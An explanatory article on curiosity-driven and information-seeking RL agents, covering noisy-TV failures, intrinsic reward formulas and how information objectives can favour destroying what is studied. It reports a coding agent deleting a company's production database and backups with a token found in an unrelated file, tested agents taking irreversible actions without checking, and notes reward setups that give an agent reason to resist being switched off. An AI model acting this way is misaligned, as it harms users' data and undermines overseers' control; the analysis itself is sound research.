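# When information-seeking drives make agents destroy what they study

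## What does it mean for an agent to seek information, and how can that destroy things?

An information-seeking agent chooses at least some of its actions for what they will reveal. A doctor who orders a blood test does this, and so does a program that opens a file to find out what is in it. Engineers build such agents because a learner that looks for evidence usually learns faster than one that waits for it. But some tests use up the thing tested or endanger the tester, and an agent with a strong enough reason to learn may run them anyway.

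People have also destroyed things to study them. In the summer of 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student working on the glacial deposits of Wheeler Peak in Nevada, had a living bristlecone pine cut down so that he could read its rings. Local mountaineers already called the tree Prometheus. Researchers normally date a living tree by drilling out a thin core, which the tree survives. Accounts differ on why Currey didn't stop at that. The National Park Service's *The Prometheus Story* lists a broken borer, a borer that was too short and a wish for a full cross-section as possible reasons, and treats only the Forest Service's permission as certain. Currey (1965), in *An Ancient Bristlecone Pine Stand in Eastern Nevada*, wrote that the section would help in compiling a long tree-ring chronology for the area. He counted 4,844 rings and estimated the tree's age at about 4,900 years, and a later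 count found 4,862 rings. It was the oldest tree anyone had dated.

Cutting down the tree did undermine a hypothesis that the oldest bristlecones grow at the western edge of the species' range. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How One Researcher Accidentally Killed One of the Oldest Trees*, Currey knew the tree was old but assumed that older ones stood nearby. He learned its exact age, which was the best reason to leave it alone, by killing it.

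An action that someone takes for what it reveals is a *probe*. A *destructive probe* ruins the thing it reveals something about.

### Agents and their beliefs

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, an *agent* is anything that chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose each action based on what it has observed so far. A *reward* is a number the agent receives with each observation, and the agent aims to collect as much total reward as it can over time.

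Many agents in this literature also hold explicit beliefs. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the results so they sum to one. The updated probabilities are its *posterior*.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) uses a Rubik's Cube to distinguish acting from finding out. Turning one face changes the puzzle, while rotating the whole cube only brings a hidden side into view. Cognitive scientists call the first kind of move pragmatic and the second epistemic. The two are separate with the cube, but not in what Liu and colleagues call probing, where the evidence does not exist until the agent disturbs something and watches what happens. In one of their examples, an agent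 in a simulated laboratory wires an unknown material into a circuit to see whether it conducts. In another, taken from a paper by Zahavy, an agent cuts an elevator's cable, which does little harm in a simulator, to create an experience from which it might form a new hypothesis.

In much earlier work, this difficulty could not arise because of how the problems were set up. In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) trained neural networks to ask as few questions as possible, for instance by uncovering a photograph a few pixels at a time until they could tell whether the person in it wore a hat. The researchers assumed that the answer to a question never changes. That assumption is harmless for a photograph, because looking at it doesn't change it, but it did not hold for Currey's tree.

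### How much a test teaches

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p(x) it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities carry one bit of entropy; certainty carries none. Bachman and colleagues point to the game of Twenty Questions, in which each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit. Twenty perfectly chosen questions can therefore single out one item among 2²⁰, a little over a million.

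*Expected information gain* is how much an agent expects an action's result to reduce the entropy of its beliefs. Suppose an old match is equally likely to be good or a dud, so the entropy of the agent's beliefs about it is 1 bit. Striking the match settles the question and reduces the entropy to zero, so the gain is 1 bit.

Suppose the agent also has a moisture meter that is right 90% of the time for both good matches and duds. If the meter reads "good", then by Bayes' rule the probability that the match is good is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. A reading of "dud" leaves the same amount, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A second such meter, with errors independent of the first, would bring the total expected gain to 0.74 bits.

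Expected information gain is an average over all the results the agent thinks possible, and it is never negative. A single result can still leave the agent less sure than before, as when a second meter contradicts the first.

Surprise differs from information, and confusing the two causes much of the trouble with curious machines. The surprise an agent expects from an observation is the entropy of its forecast. Before the test, the agent gives even odds to the match lighting, the meter reading "good", and a tossed coin landing heads.

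| Action | Expected surprise | Expected information gain about the match | The match afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike it | 1 bit | 1 bit | Burnt, or a known dud |
| Read the meter | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | Intact |
| Toss a coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | Intact |

The two numeric columns differ by the *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is randomness that no data can remove, such as how a fair coin will land. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more data can remove, such as whether the match is good. An agent rewarded for surprise has no reason to prefer the match to the coin, but one rewarded for information gain will prefer the match and strike it. Neither reward depends on the last column of the table.

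### Knowledge as an end and as a means

An agent may want to know whether the match is good for two quite different reasons.

An agent may seek information because it is rewarded for finding things out. *Intrinsic reward* is reward that an agent gives itself for learning or novelty, apart from success at a task. Bachman and colleagues added an intrinsic reward to the ordinary task reward, crediting each question by how much its answer improved the network's guess about the whole hidden picture. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) defines *curiosity* in people similarly, as an intrinsic drive to explore, seek understanding and ask questions. The extreme case is the *knowledge-seeking agent*, an idealised Bayesian agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment. Such an agent would not value a match as a source of fire. It might still preserve a match if it could learn more from it later,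 but its objective gives no weight to a lasting loss to somebody else.

An agent may also need the answer for some other purpose. A camper with a single match has to decide whether to walk back for more before dark. Knowing whether the match works could change that decision, but striking it at noon to find out would be foolish, because even a good match would then be used up and the camper would have no fire. Liu and colleagues give the usual rule for such cases: weigh how much looking should improve the later decision against the downsides of looking, and always include deciding now among the options. Under that rule, information that could not change the decision has no value, however much of it there is.

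An agent with a goal besides gathering information has a reason to stop looking, and a reason to avoid damaging what it studies if it will need it afterwards. A camper who wants a fire, for example, spares the match needed to light it. But these reasons don't protect anything the goal leaves out.

### What cannot be undone

An *irreversible action* is one after which the earlier state, or an equally good one, can no longer be reached. By this definition, burning one match from a full box is hardly irreversible, because the other matches will do. An ecophysiologist quoted in Smithsonian magazine recalls a belief in the 1960s that trees "were a renewable resource and they would grow back". That is true of trees in general, but replacing Prometheus would take about 4,900 years.

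Researchers in automated planning use a stricter definition that also allows for chance. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action strongly reversible if, whatever its outcome, some policy can end only in the original state. An action is weakly reversible if some policy has a chance of returning to that state from every outcome. It is irreversible if it is not weakly reversible from any of the relevant starting states.

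For software the conditions are more concrete, and people tend to underestimate them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first requirement. Deleting a public message fails the third, because its readers still know what it contained. Even a restoration that looks perfect can do new damage. In one of the paper's tests, dropping a newly created database table made the database look as it had at the start, but also erased a row that someone else had since added.

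An agent's beliefs are easier to reset than the world it acts on. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which deals with agents built on language models, divides an agent's situation into an epistemic state and a world state. The epistemic state is data, so a programmer can always roll it back by cutting the agent's context (the running text it works from) to an earlier point. The world state can be rolled back only in part, depending on what the agent did. If an agent strikes a match to find out whether it works, cutting the context erases what the agent learned but does not restore the match.

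A *trap* is a set of states that an agent cannot leave once it has entered. An *ergodic environment* has no traps, because every state can be reached from every other. Under this definition, even burning a match puts the agent in a trap, since the match can never be whole again, so what matters is how good the states inside the trap are. Sometimes the agent loses only the chance to learn something. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an environment with two hidden bits. The agent's first action reveals whichever bit it picks, and every later observation is a zero, so no policy can learn both bits.

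Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodic environments, in which an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that this assumption rules out the danger. Training in a simulator that restarts after each attempt has a similar effect, because the agent can cut the elevator cable a thousand times and the simulator restores it each time.

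### Five failures

An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a source of endless randomness, which researchers call a *noisy TV*. Viteri and colleagues give a version in which this distraction causes a lasting loss. A machine has an alarm that may or may not ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between an inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and a play mode, which keeps a display of random digits and colours running. The agent knows the display's rules in advance, so watching it teaches the agent nothing. Yet when later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones, every policy that maximises surprise skips the inspection. The agent damages nothing, but it gives up its only chance to inspect the machine and learn whether the alarm will ever ring.

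In other cases the agent does learn, but it damages what it studies. Striking a match to find out whether it works, for example, uses it up. The damage can also be subtler. Liu and colleagues note that probing another agent, or a group, may alter the behaviour the inquiry is meant to reveal. The investigator then has a changed subject and doubtful evidence about how it behaved before.

An agent can destroy itself by exploring, because it is part of the world it explores. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but not knowing for certain bothered him. An agent that had to test every such possibility would eventually jump. They prove that, under a stated assumption about the environment, an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventually optimal behaviour in every computable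 environment ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means roughly that it has lost even the ability to destroy itself.

An agent can do harm while gathering information it needs for another purpose. If it is looking for the cause of a slow website, it might switch off servers one by one to see which of them matters. It does this to get a diagnosis, not out of curiosity or any interest in the customers whose orders disappear. Extra observations can also do harm without breaking anything, and Liu and colleagues list greater exposure of private or secure data as one drawback. Currey studied old trees partly to learn about something else. He took cores and sections from them to set minimum ages for the glacial features they stood on.

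A less curious researcher might have spared Prometheus, but less curiosity would also make an agent more likely to destroy something because it didn't check first. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database and its backups. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) relays Crane's account that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because the hosting company's interface let a single call wipe the data and the backups without confirmation. Some of the details came from the agent's own report, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production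 database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about them. The data was eventually recovered.

Controlled tests are better evidence than one founder's story. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation, using a tool whose effects the agent could not undo. In one condition, two reservations matched the name, but the search displayed only one of them, along with a count of two. The agent could open the other with a single read-only call. Of 36 earlier models, 23 took the irreversible action in more than half of their runs; when the search displayed both records, only 6 did. Agents rarely acted after opening the second record, but they acted in about three quarters of the runs in which they didn't open it. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record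 and then never acted. But when the search returned one match and gave no sign of another, those models acted in 93 to 100% of runs. The tool's description had led them to expect a complete list, so they had little reason not to act.

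## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise?

Engineers give learning agents curiosity mainly because reward for the task itself can be very rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and an agent that presses buttons at random may never find one. A common answer is to pay the agent, at every step,

r = rₑ + β rᵢ,

where rₑ is the reward from the game, rᵢ is the intrinsic reward and β sets the weight of the intrinsic part. This can work very well. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, ran an agent on intrinsic reward alone, and it consistently found more than half of the game's rooms. Their best agent with both rewards often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

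Curious agents get stuck on noise because of the formula for their intrinsic reward, rᵢ. Several formulas look like reasonable measures of learning but reward an agent just as much for watching static.

### What each signal pays for

The oldest signal is *prediction error*. The agent trains a model to forecast what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the mistake. Pathak and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 with the formula

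rᵢ = ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s, a)‖².

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the state that follows. The network φ compresses an observation into a short list of numbers, called features, and φ̂(s, a) is the model's prediction of the features of s′. Pathak and colleagues trained φ to keep only what the agent's actions can affect, so the features should leave out a flickering background that the agent cannot change.

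A model tends to make large errors where it has seen little data, so large errors can be a sign of unexplored places, but they can also have other causes. Burda and colleagues list four causes of error: too little data, random outcomes, a model that is too simple or lacks information it needs, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the lack of data is a good reason to explore. Static on a television is random, so an agent keeps making errors for as long as it watches.

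*Random network distillation*, the method that Burda and colleagues proposed, takes the randomness out of the prediction problem. One network, f, gets random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, learns to copy f's output on the observations the agent has met, and the reward is

rᵢ = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The agent now only has to reproduce the output of a fixed function of what it currently sees, rather than forecast what will happen. The same image always has the same right answer, so familiar images should stop producing reward.

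*Learning progress* pays for the fall in error instead of the error:

rᵢ = (old model's error on this step) − (updated model's error on this step).

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions gets almost no reward from static, because its errors are large both before and after each update. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trace this approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 1991 he published a version of curiosity based on raw prediction error, and also proposed this first remedy for its attraction to noise. The remedy was slow to catch on, and as late as 2018 Burda and colleagues considered measures of improvement too computationally demanding to run at scale.

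*Information gain* pays for the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, from w before an observation to w′ after it:

rᵢ = H(w) − H(w′).

One can also measure how far the beliefs moved, using the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)),

which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a single observation the drop in entropy and KL(w′‖w) can differ, but their expected values are equal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses the KL form and credits it to a knowledge-seeking agent that Laurent Orseau and colleagues described in 2013.

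### Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau and colleagues defined three such agents, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set side by side. All three hold a set of hypotheses ν with probabilities w(ν), and all three forecast an observation e by averaging over them:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

The agents differ only in their rewards. The Square agent receives −ξ(e) and the Shannon agent −log ξ(e), so both get more reward for observations they considered less likely. The KL agent receives the drop in the entropy of its beliefs.

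In a world without chance, an agent can learn well by seeking observations it can't predict. Every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1, so an observation is unpredictable only if the hypotheses disagree about it, and making it rules some of them out. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that, for the class of all deterministic computable environments, the entropy-seeking agent has the same guarantee of eventual optimality as the information-seeking one.

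Chance separates them. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive the expected information gain of an action as a difference of two entropies, which in the notation used here is

expected gain = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) H(ν).

The Shannon agent's expected reward is H(ξ), the total unpredictability. The KL agent's expected reward leaves out the unpredictability that the hypotheses forecast. It equals Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), the average distance between each hypothesis's forecast and the combined forecast ξ. If every hypothesis the agent still takes seriously predicts the same static, these distances are all zero and the KL agent has no reason to watch.

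### A fair coin tossed forever

In this example, an agent can toss a fair coin as often as it likes. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The agent knows the coin is fair, except in the last row of the table, where it starts out thinking every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Signal | Reward per toss in the long run | Total after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 250 |
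| Shannon surprise | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| Random network distillation | Falls to 0 | Levels off |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain, coin known to be fair | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain, bias unknown | Falls towards 0 | About 4.4 bits |

The best forecast of a fair coin is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however much an agent practices. The Square agent gets −0.5 per toss but −1 for watching anything it can predict with certainty, so it tosses the coin too.

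Random network distillation avoids getting stuck on the coin only because the coin has just two faces. Once f̂ has learned the right output for a picture of heads and a picture of tails, it has no errors left to correct. This would not be true of a television that never shows the same picture twice.

The KL agent loses interest in a coin as it learns whether the coin is fair. Suppose it gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it has two heads. It expects heads with probability 0.75, so the entropy of its forecast is 0.81 bits. A toss has 1 bit of noise if the coin is fair and none if it has two heads, an average of 0.5 bits. The agent therefore expects to learn 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits from the first toss, another 0.24 from the second and 0.17 from the third. If tails ever comes up, it knows the coin is fair, and further tosses teach it nothing. The Shannon agent would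 still expect a reward of one bit from every further toss, because the outcomes remain unpredictable.

### Fixed laws run out, changing facts do not

The sum of all the gains in the two-headed example cannot exceed 1 bit, because the agent was only 1 bit uncertain to begin with. The general argument takes one line. Let H₀ be the entropy of the agent's beliefs at the start and Hₙ their entropy after n observations. Each reward is the difference between one entropy and the next, so the intermediate terms cancel:

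(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ ≤ H₀.

An agent that knows a maze but not which of its 100 squares holds a prize can gain at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information over its life.

The bound holds only if the starting entropy is finite. A coin's bias can take infinitely many values, and the total information gained about it keeps growing, though extremely slowly. It is about 4.4 bits after a thousand tosses and about 9.4 after a million. Caron and colleagues prove that the gain from each new observation shrinks towards zero in a broad class of problems, provided that the noise is Gaussian, the agent's prior has not ruled out the truth, and the hypotheses can be distinguished from the data. The gain shrinks more slowly when the law is harder to learn. They give a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions,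 and α measures how smooth the law is. When d equals α, a thousand times more data makes the gain only about ten times smaller. They also point out that prediction error is not guaranteed to shrink to zero when the world is noisy.

All of this concerns *laws*, the fixed rules by which an environment works. Engineers may also want an agent to learn the current *state* of the world. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin under a cup once a minute, and an agent may lift the cup before the next toss. The agent already knows the machine's law completely, but each look still gives it exactly 1 bit of information about how the coin landed. If it earns reward for information about the hidden state, it can collect 1,440 bits a day for as long as the machine runs. The cancelling sum no longer limits the total, because each toss restores the entropy that the last look removed.

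The KL agent's immunity to noise depends partly on what its hypotheses are about. If they are about fixed laws, it leaves the cup alone. But if the reward also counts uncertainty about what is under the cup right now, the agent can keep earning information gain from random changes, which is the noisy TV problem again. Leaving all changing facts out of the reward is not much of a solution, since a warehouse robot, for example, needs to know where people are standing.

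### Agents in front of televisions

Aslanides and colleagues tested the three knowledge-seeking agents in AIXIjs, a small open-source simulator, and averaged the results over 50 runs per agent. Each agent explored a maze on a 10 × 10 grid with one dispenser, a square that paid out 75% of the time and otherwise looked like any empty square. In one version, the agents knew the layout and were unsure only where the dispenser was. Once the Square and Shannon agents found it, they stayed there, because its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. Once the KL agent found it, it had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, so it visited slightly more squares than the other two.

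In the other version, the agents also had to learn the layout, and held separate beliefs about each square. The KL agent now explored much more than the other two. In one run it had found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. The paper also describes a purpose-built trap, a square that emits random symbols from an alphabet so large that each symbol is less likely than any observation from the rest of the maze. The Square and Shannon agents are vulnerable to it by design.

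These agents are tiny and their beliefs are exact. In 2018, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al.) trained neural network agents on prediction error alone in 54 standard environments. The agents did surprisingly well in many games, though they never saw the scores. The study then tested the television thought experiment by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel. The Next Web (2018) reported a significant dip in performance. Pathak's features don't solve this problem because they filter out only what the agent cannot affect, and the agent can change what the television shows.

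Random network distillation, which followed a few months later, handles noise less well than its formula suggests. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it with an agent that carried a television through a 3D maze and could watch it at any time. Each look produced a new image of white noise, and the method gave its highest rewards for watching. Adding a memory for past surprises made the television less attractive, but watching it still earned the most reward. The target network does give every image a fixed output for the agent to predict, as intended, but an agent that never sees the same image twice has little chance to learn those outputs.

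How much this hurts performance depends on the task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) turned one room of a four-room maze into a noisy TV by adding a randomly changing number to the agent's observation at every step. An agent with a curiosity bonus from random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that learned to reach a goal without the bonus, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. It also scored higher on a plain count of places visited, with 91% coverage against 36%, because each random reading counted as a new place.

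Some environments already contain a noisy TV without a researcher adding one. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives through mazes robbing banks, and the banks move to random positions each time the car leaves a maze and comes back. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that an agent trained with Pathak's method repeatedly drove in and out while dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would go off.

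### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own remedy, the *aleatoric mapping agent*, learns to predict how wrong it will be. Its network makes two forecasts, one of the next observation, μ̂, and one of the variance of each part of that observation, σ̂². The reward is the squared error minus the error that the network expected from noise:

rᵢ = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η Σ σ̂²,

where η is a weight, normally 1 or 2. For the fair coin, with η at 1, this comes to 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

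They first tested the new network on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the identical image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error network kept giving much larger rewards for the 1s, but the new network learned to reward both equally. They then built grid mazes of four and six rooms in which one otherwise useless action scrambled about half of the next observation. The scrambling crippled the ordinary curious agent and badly hurt random network distillation, but hardly affected the new agent.

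An *ensemble* also coped in these mazes. It is a group of networks trained on the same task, and the agent's reward is their disagreement. Caron and colleagues show that a suitable measure of disagreement approximates expected information gain, so the ensemble should ignore noise. But in *Super Mario Bros.*, it did worse when the extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and worse still when the photographs were replaced with random pixels. Only the aleatoric mapping agent avoided collapse on random pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's estimate of how much it has left to learn fails when the trap holds many new states. The theorem about information gain is sound, but an agent benefits from it only to the extent that its approximation is good.

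With no television, random network distillation and Pathak's method still explored the video games better than the new agent did. The new agent also needs tuning. One setting controls how strongly training penalises the network for forecasting a large variance. In the grid mazes with the noise source, an agent with this setting at 0.1 reached 92 new states, while at 1 it reached 5. In Mario, the value that took the agent furthest without a television (1,092 units of distance) was also the worst with one (451). An engineer who doesn't know how noisy the world will be has no obvious way to choose the setting. The variance forecasts are also least reliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where a curious agent is trying to go.

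### Paying for improvement

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, went back to learning progress and found a cheaper way to compute it. Their method, *Learning Progress Monitoring*, doesn't need to keep the old model. It trains a second network, g, to predict how large the old model's error would have been, and pays

rᵢ = g(s, a) − log MSE(s′),

where MSE is the current model's mean squared error on the new observation. On pure noise the reward on any one step may land above or below zero, but it averages out to about zero once the networks have settled. They prove that an idealised version of this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and never smaller than a fixed multiple of it. The proof assumes well-behaved Gaussian noise, and it leaves open by how much the reward can overstate what the agent has learned.

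On the handwritten digits, the reward for both kinds of pair faded to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400, and for part of that time its reward was higher for the random pairs. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, Hou and colleagues tried a wall of flickering pixels and, separately, an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. Their agent visited the most places in both tests, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without the noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states visited the most, 1,276.

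The trade-off is clearest in their test on MountainCar, a simple control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible states into 100 bins and counted how many each method reached, averaged over five runs. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and returned random readings.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
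|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Pathak's prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

Pathak's method was close to the best without noise but the worst with it. Learning Progress Monitoring dropped the least when noise was added, but it scored well below the ensemble without noise. Its lead over the ensemble under noise is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 15 points). The aleatoric mapping agent did badly even without noise, but it is sensitive to its settings, and they may explain this better than a flaw in the idea.

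The results in Atari games are stronger. Learning Progress Monitoring came first in four of six comparisons. Noise cut its score in *Space Invaders* by only 3.9%, while the method that did best without noise lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. It requires one additional network, whereas an ensemble needs several full models and a proper Bayesian treatment needs more computation than most visual tasks allow. The old objection that learning progress takes too much computation therefore mostly no longer applies. The method now looks like the best practical choice for environments known to contain distracting noise, though an ensemble may well explore more in environments without it.

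The agents that watched these televisions lost time and sometimes score, but nothing was destroyed. Even the dynamite in *Bank Heist* mattered to the agent only because it was unpredictable. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, the lasting loss came from the lock on the choice. An agent cured of its attraction to noise will ignore the coin but still strike the match, so the cure doesn't make it less destructive.

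## When does an information objective favour breaking the thing studied?

Expected information gain measures only a change in an agent's beliefs. It has no term for the state of the world after the action, so burning a match to learn whether it works earns the same reward as reading a perfect meter that answers the same question.

Damage can still indirectly reduce an agent's rewards, because a ruined object usually offers less to learn from than an intact one. Most agents plan several steps ahead, so they have a reason to spare an object while they expect to learn more from it. The strength of that reason depends on the discount, the factor by which agents shrink later rewards.

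### Dissolve it now or watch it first?

In a simple example, an agent is rewarded only for information gain and has one object to study. The object's composition is one of four equally likely kinds (2 bits of uncertainty), and the agent can learn it only by dissolving the object. The object's behaviour is one of two equally likely kinds (1 bit), and the agent can learn it only by watching the intact object for one step. The agent multiplies each reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

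Dissolving the object at once earns 2 bits and ends any chance of seeing how it behaves. Watching first and dissolving afterwards earns 1 + 2γ. The agent therefore waits only if

1 + 2γ > 2, which means γ > 1/2.

It dissolves the object either way. Patience gets the agent one more fact and gets the object one more step.

More generally, if the next look would yield b bits and dissolving the object would yield c, the agent puts off dissolving it when b > (1 − γ)c. Burda and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for the intrinsic reward in most of their experiments. At that value, our agent would keep watching as long as each look yielded more than 0.02 bits, which could protect an object for some time. If the object behaved randomly with an unknown rate, like the coin of unknown bias, the next look would yield less than 0.02 bits after about 35 looks, and the agent would dissolve the object.

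The agent may still destroy the object even when a harmless test is available. Suppose the agent also has a scanner that reads the object's composition without touching it, but at only one bit per step.

| Plan | Reward | With γ = 0.4 | With γ = 0.9 | The object afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolve at once | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Gone |
| Watch, then dissolve | 1 + 2γ | 1.80 | 2.80 | Gone |
| Watch, then scan twice | 1 + γ + γ² | 1.56 | 2.71 | Intact |

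Dissolving is always better than scanning when γ is below 1, because it delivers both bits immediately and the scan delays one. At γ = 1 the agent is indifferent between them. A slower scanner does worse. At γ = 0.9, a scan that takes 20 steps at 0.1 bits each is worth 0.88 bits, compared with 2 for dissolving.

The agent prefers the scan when it needs the object intact for something later. Suppose the behaviour shows only on the third step, as with a cocoon that may or may not open. The agent can scan during the first two steps and then watch, which earns 1 + γ + γ². That beats dissolving at once if γ is above about 0.62. Without a scanner, the agent would have to wait two steps without learning anything before watching and then dissolving, which beats dissolving at once only if γ is above about 0.86. The scanner also removes the reason to dissolve the object at the end, since the agent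 already knows what it is made of. But the agent has no reason to keep the object either, because it now expects 0 bits from every action, including dissolving.

In the version in the table, a small penalty for dissolving would change the plan. Once the agent has watched, scanning is worth 1 + γ and dissolving is worth 2, so any penalty above 1 − γ bits makes it scan. At γ = 0.9, that threshold is 0.1 bits. Deciding how large the penalty should be for the loss of a real object is much harder, and a later section covers it.

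Whether an agent gains by destroying objects also depends on what its hypotheses are about. Imagine a thousand such objects, each with its own independent composition, holding 2,000 bits in total. An agent rewarded for learning about individual objects gains 2 bits with each one it dissolves. An agent that is rewarded only for learning laws, and already knows that the four compositions are equally common, has no reason to dissolve any. If all the objects instead shared one composition, dissolving a single object would reveal the composition of the other 999.

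*Montezuma's Revenge* contains a similar choice. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but opening a door uses up the key. One room lies behind two doors, so reaching it means leaving two easier doors shut. Burda and colleagues report that their agent rarely found this strategy, because the curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh the reward for using them early. The early doors also brought points in the game, so this isn't a pure case of curiosity. But the agent did use up keys it needed to see more of the game, even though its intrinsic reward was meant to make it explore further.

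### The same object under different rewards

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) shows that engineers can replace an agent's intrinsic motivation while keeping its methods for forming beliefs and choosing actions. Two agents with identical beliefs but different motivations may then treat the same object in opposite ways.

Surprise and information gain both draw an agent towards things it can't yet predict. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned this around. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", and the reward is

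r = log p(s),

where s is the state the agent has just reached and p(s) is its estimate, from what it has seen so far in the episode, of how common that state is. Familiar states pay best. Berseth and colleagues argue that living things survive by keeping their surroundings orderly, and that in a world full of disruptions an agent must acquire real skills to do the same.

The table compares these rewards for an agent with a hammer in front of the coin machine from the previous section, which tosses a fair coin under a cup once a minute. It lists long-run reward in bits per minute.

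| What the reward pays for | Machine runs, agent looks | Machine runs, agent looks away | Machine smashed, coin stays on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information about how the coin lies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty about how the coin lies | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Familiar observations | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar beliefs about the coin | −1 | −1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise or information about the coin has a reason to keep the machine running, and even to stop others from switching it off. An agent rewarded for certainty can keep looking at the coin or smash the machine, which frees it to look at other things. An agent that wants familiar observations can look away. But if the reward also depends on what the agent believes about the coin while the cup is down, looking away is not enough, and the agent has a reason to smash the machine.

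Rewarding information gain is nearly the same as rewarding certainty when the fact being studied never changes, because the total gain is largest when the least uncertainty remains. The two differ when the fact keeps changing, as when a coin is tossed repeatedly. Each new toss gives an agent rewarded for information gain more to learn, but it makes an agent rewarded for certainty uncertain again, so that agent has a reason to prevent the toss.

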